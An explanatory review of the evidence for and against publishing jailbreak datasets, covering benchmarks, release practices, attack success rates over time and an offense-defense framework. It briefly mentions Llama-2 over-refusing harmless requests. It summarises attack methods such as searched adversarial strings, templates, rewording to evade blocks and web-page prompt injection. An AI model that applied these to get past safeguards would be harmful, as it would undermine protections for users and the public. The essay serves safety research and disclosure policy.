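Labels that record which attacks succeeded help attackers decide which prompts to try first and developers decide which to block first. The labels are only as accurate as the judge that assigned them. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three human experts on 300 prompts and replies. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time and counted 64% of the harmless replies as successful attacks. The best judge, a language model, agreed 91% of the time. Labelling a dataset by set phrases would make its attacks look far more dangerous than they are.

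### From AdvBench to JailbreakBench

Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, in July 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used a computer search to find strings of text that made open-weight models comply with such requests, and showed that the same strings could work on commercial models whose parameters they couldn't see.

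The researchers told the companies behind the commercial models before publishing, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. They still disclosed the method in full. They reasoned that the method was simple, that similar techniques had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually find it. They thought the added harm was small for now, but that the risk would grow as models began to act on their own.

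*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies jailbreaks that hobbyists had written. Its 15,140 prompts were posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and come from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, most of which shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

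Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, the research group LMSYS and the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. When they submitted their paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the report, although they also write that FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

JailbreakBench followed in 2024. Its creators tested four known attacks on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama-2, and two OpenAI models. They shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing everything. The table gives the share of the 100 requests on which each attack succeeded.

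| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated strings (Zou and colleagues, 2023) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Most popular hand-written template (2023) | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts refined by another model (2023) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Template combined with random search (2024) | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The strings used on the OpenAI models came from Vicuna, so the first row gives a transfer result. They worked on nearly half of the 100 requests with GPT-3.5 but on only four with GPT-4, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 10%. Chao and colleagues found lower rates for this attack than earlier work reported, and think their harder requests and stricter judge explain most of the difference. OpenAI may also have blocked some strings after Zou and colleagues' warning.

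Later collections were much larger. *CySecBench* (2025) released 12,662 requests for code that could be used in cyberattacks. It says earlier datasets covered too many unrelated subjects and asked questions too open-ended to score reliably. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that language models wrote and filtered the *CySecBench* requests, which fall into ten types of attack.

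The same review gives CySecBench's success rates as 88.4% on Gemini, 65.4% on ChatGPT and 17.4% on Claude. The researchers got these rates by applying a separate jailbreak technique to a sample of the requests, so the rates don't show how often the models would comply with the 12,662 requests as written.

*SoK* (2025) introduced JailbreakDB, which combines 445,752 prompts from 48 sources and labels each as a plain request or one that uses a jailbreak technique. The paper also released 166,200 output records from running the same 100 prompts through 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence.

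### How much to release

The most cautious researchers publish only overall results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight open-weight models and found that known attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons withheld the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence under controlled conditions.

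*JailBound* (2026) also withholds its prompts and attack records but releases its code. If the code can generate new prompts, withholding the originals only stops people who can't run the code. The paper also withholds its trained models, which may make the attack harder to recreate.

AdvBench and CySecBench contain requests without attack prompts, which makes them much safer to release than a set of tested jailbreaks. But the CySecBench paper also describes a jailbreak technique, which a skilled reader could combine with the requests.

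Other researchers publish attack prompts once developers have had a chance to block them, or collect prompts that are already online. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies, so they expected their published examples to fail. Most of Shen and colleagues' prompts came from public websites. Relying on a patch is difficult because an outsider can seldom confirm that every affected developer has made one.

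A researcher can also publish the prompts and leave out only the model's replies. The MHJ dataset, for example, has 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreak conversations but no model replies, according to *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026).

Researchers must apply for access to some datasets. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* planned to make its code public but to give its prompts only to genuine researchers who ask. This restriction protects less than it seems to, because anyone can already download AdvBench and CySecBench, two of the four collections the prompt bank draws on. It mainly limits access to the new labels and the convenience of a single, cleaner set.

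*AutoRed* (2025) requires users to accept a responsible-use policy, and its researchers removed highly sensitive and illegal material before releasing the dataset. The filtering probably matters more than the policy, since a malicious user can accept the terms without intending to follow them.

| Level of release | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Success rates, sometimes with code | *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, *JailBound* |
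| Requests only | Harmful requests without a way past the safeguards | AdvBench, CySecBench |
| Patched or already public prompts | Attacks that developers have had a chance to block | The examples in Zou and colleagues' paper, Shen and colleagues' collection |
| Access on application | Prompts, for people who qualify or accept conditions | *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, *AutoRed* |
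| Everything public | Prompts, replies or output records, and labels | JailbreakBench, JailbreakDB |

### What developers test with

A public dataset helps defenders only if they use it. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open datasets on language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They cover bias and harmful advice as well as attacks. Thirteen of them, all from August 2023 or later, consist of jailbreaks or similar prompts.

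The researchers then looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular public ranking in July 2024. Developers had reported numerical results from at least one safety test for 16 of them. For 13 of those 16, they reported results on at least one open dataset. For 11 of the 16, they used their own undisclosed data, and for three they used only that data.

Developers used only 14 open datasets across all 29 releases, and six of those appeared once. The most common was TruthfulQA, which appeared in eight releases and tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Only one of the five most common datasets tested how models respond to people trying to make them misbehave. Three releases used that dataset, which is Anthropic's collection of attacks.

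These figures suggest that most public attack datasets had little direct effect on the tests developers reported. But developers may have run other tests without reporting them, and the review covers models that are now more than two years old. Google's team used JailbreakBench's requests in its work on Gemini 1.5 within two months of the collection's first release.

### The case for publishing

Publishing an attack dataset lets other researchers check the results. Chao and colleagues complain that many jailbreak studies can't be reproduced because the researchers withhold their prompts or code. When Chao's team repeated the 2023 attack under their own conditions, the success rates fell, which readers of the original paper could not have known.

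MLCommons responds by giving trusted people private access. That can work for an audit, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. The benchmark's researchers include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which develop models. A critic of one of those companies might reasonably want to check the results without anyone's approval.

Developers can also use public prompts as training data. Chao and colleagues hoped that their collection would help developers train models to resist jailbreaks. JailbreakDB includes more than a million harmless prompts, which a developer needs to keep a filter from blocking ordinary users. But few researchers have built datasets for training. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 datasets they reviewed were for testing only, and just six consisted of examples of good behaviour made specifically for training.

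Large developers need public training data less, because they can train a filter from a few examples and exchange attacks through the Frontier Model Forum. Small developers gain more from a published dataset, since they may have neither a bug bounty nor contacts at other companies. Small models, including those made by large developers, may also need the most help. MLCommons found that attacks increased unsafe replies by about 21 percentage points on average in the three smaller models it tested, compared with less than 8 points across all eight models. It calls the result for small models preliminary.

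However, free data doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the tests. Developers reported no safety evaluation for 13 of the 29 releases in the review, and did not mention safety at all when they announced two well-known open-weight models, Mixtral and Command R.

The last argument is that publication pressures developers to act. The popular template in JailbreakBench failed on both OpenAI models, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because so many people were using it. It also failed on Llama-2, but that model refused more than 60% of the collection's harmless requests, so excessive caution may explain that result.

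This is weak evidence for publishing datasets in particular. The template had spread through a website before any researcher put it in a benchmark, and OpenAI could have found it on that website. A public jailbreak may still get attention sooner than a private one, because it gets a higher score for discoverability on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

### The case against publishing

The most immediate risk is that a dataset gives people working attacks on unpatched models. Chao and colleagues reply that the code for most attacks is already public, so malicious users can produce their own prompts. They are right about the code, since *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 attack methods and its table shows open-source code for 28 of them.

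But the code is much less convenient than a finished prompt. Producing the computer-generated strings for Vicuna took an average of 256,000 queries, while using a stored string takes only one. Finished prompts therefore help people who lack the time, money or skill to run the code. This matters most for open-weight models, because a prompt that works on a copy of the model will keep working on that copy.

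The people who gain most from published attack prompts are those who can run a model, or use a service that hosts one, but can't modify it. Skilled attackers have less use for the prompts, because if they can download a model, they can also retrain it to stop refusing.

The second risk is that the replies contain harmful instructions. Chao and colleagues argue that search engines already provide most of the information their requests seek, and that 100 requests add little to it. By default, their tests also stopped each reply after 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, which is enough for a phishing email but usually not for detailed technical instructions.

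The argument was reasonable for the models of 2024. It weakens as models improve, because a reply may organise, correct and explain information that a search engine would return in fragments. Researchers can usually avoid the problem by leaving out the replies, as the MHJ team did, and showing them only to people who need to check the labels.

Publication can also make a dataset less useful as a test, because developers may train their models on the published prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety filters from seven organisations on new prompts and reported a performance drop of 57.2%. The researchers suspect that developers had trained filters on public benchmarks. The new prompts may also have been harder, which could explain part of the drop.

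New datasets also often reuse old ones. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the SafetyPrompts review, 34 took some or all of their material from earlier collections. JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench. Researchers were still testing models on AdvBench in April 2026, as *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. A developer that trained on AdvBench in 2023 could therefore score better on several later tests without making its model safer in general.

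Two of the reasons for publishing therefore conflict. If developers train on the prompts, as Chao and colleagues suggest, the prompts soon stop being a fair test. MLCommons avoids this in its general safety benchmark by splitting more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set.

### How long published attacks keep working

Shen and colleagues tested the same hobbyist jailbreaks on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They grouped similar prompts and reported the largest groups separately from the rest.

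| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success without a jailbreak | Average, large groups | Best prompt, large groups | Average, other groups | Best prompt, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the questions included requests for legal, financial and political help, which the model often answered anyway. For questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks from the large groups raised the success rate on the March version from about 5% to 52%.

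Jailbreaks worked nearly as well in June as in March but had lost most of their effect by November. The model still answered the questions without a jailbreak as often as before, so OpenAI had apparently blocked known jailbreaks without making the model more cautious overall. When the researchers added a simple sum to the blocked prompts, the November version refused to answer the sum too.

Small changes in wording were enough to get around the block, raising the success rate of the best large-group prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged. A published prompt can therefore stop working within months while a close variant still works.

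Later studies mostly rerun published methods, which can generate new prompts for each model. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. However, larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak with complicated prompts because they were better at following them.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a persuasion technique from 2024. The technique succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The tests may not have used identical attempts on all three models, but the result for Fable 5.1 is a reason not to assume that every new version resists old attacks better than the last.

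Small open-weight models are in a much worse position. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 73 prompts taken from or inspired by online forums, public datasets and research papers. Excluding timeouts, 49 of 53 attempts succeeded on a small Gemma model, 36 of 52 on a small Llama model and 8 of 55 on a small Qwen model. The Qwen result shows that even a very small model can resist many familiar jailbreaks. Models this small may also give less useful help when they comply.

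None of these studies tracks how well the prompts in a single public dataset work on successive models, from the dataset's release to the leading models of 2026. Anyone with access to the models could do this cheaply, and the results would show how quickly the risk from a published prompt declines.

### Whether malicious users copy them

Shen and colleagues cite evidence that jailbreak prompts increasingly appear in underground services that misuse public language models. This shows that criminals use jailbreaks, but they could have taken them from forums, bought them or written them. Only two of the 1,405 prompts in their collection came from an open dataset. However, the datasets they searched were general prompt collections, so this is weak evidence about whether people copy prompts from attack research.

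The closest evidence of real use concerns prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected hidden instructions that people had placed on live web pages and tested them on models of several sizes. The instructions took effect in 4.2% of trials on small models and 0.6% of trials on closed commercial ones. The rates could be low because the people who wrote the instructions hadn't read the research, because published attacks no longer work well, or because the instructions were aimed at a particular product that the researchers didn't test.

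None of these studies measured how often malicious users take prompts from research datasets, so people who say publication leads to misuse are partly guessing, as are people who say it is harmless because attackers have better sources.

A developer could check whether misuse rose after a public dataset's release by searching its records for the dataset's prompts and comparing the months before and after. It would have to separate researchers' tests from misuse, since researchers would probably account for most of the matches. Dataset creators could help by including a few harmless marker prompts that exist nowhere else, so that developers could tell when someone had run the whole collection.

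### When publication helps defence more than attack

Without those measurements, a researcher has to judge each dataset by its likely effects. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a method in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote the paper after a dispute over whether OpenAI should have released its GPT-2 language model. Supporters of openness in that dispute borrowed many of their arguments from software security.

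To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people in what the two call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. This group is large for jailbreak prompts, because using one may require only copying and pasting.

To judge how much publication would help defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily that solution would spread. By these criteria, publishing software flaws helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch in weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The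 only complete remedy was to replace the locks, so building owners could do little with the warning.

They tentatively conclude that openness improves security less in AI than in software, and that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They were thinking mainly of misuse that exploits society, such as using a synthetic voice to imitate a chief executive. Jailbreaks are closer to software flaws when the model is hosted, and closer to the lock when its weights are open.

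Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else will publish the same work soon, or that one more paper adds little to what is already available. If every researcher reasons this way, the field can release a great deal of dangerous material in small steps. They suggest that researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Zou and colleagues partly relied on this kind of excuse when they noted that other jailbreaks were already widespread. Their argument that any dedicated team could find the technique is stronger, because Shevlane and Dafoe do consider whether attackers could discover it themselves.

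Shen and colleagues' collection does fairly well under this framework. About two thirds of the prompts came from sources other than Discord, most of them open to everyone. The rest came from Discord servers, which require an invitation link, so the collection did make some prompts easier to find. But finding prompts was easier for an attacker than identifying the effective ones. In the smaller groups, only 16 of the 129 prompts tested succeeded more than 95% of the time. Publishing the prompts without ranking them would leave attackers to do most of the testing themselves.

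Publication probably helped defenders more than attackers, except for open-weight models. OpenAI could monitor the forums itself, but a small developer probably wouldn't have found the six Discord servers and eight other sources. Companies that host their models could also block the prompts centrally, though imperfectly.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, uses 28 jailbreaks collected from Anthropic's bug bounty, testers at the British and American AI safety institutes, and published papers. Most came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. Each applies a fixed template, so a user would not need another model to construct the attack.

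If someone published all 28 jailbreaks as working templates, attackers could easily use techniques that most of them couldn't have discovered. Anthropic already has the reports from its own bounty. Other developers might learn something new, but they could get the templates privately. The jailbroken models also keep their abilities, as the paper's title indicates, which increases the potential harm. For these reasons, it would be better to publish the success rates and send the templates only to developers whose models are vulnerable to them.

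Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers can favour defenders by releasing defensive tools. Here, that could mean a filter trained on the 28 templates. They warn, however, that attackers can practise against a freely available detector until they find something it misses. A researcher who wanted to help small developers might therefore offer the filter as a hosted service and limit how often each person can query it.
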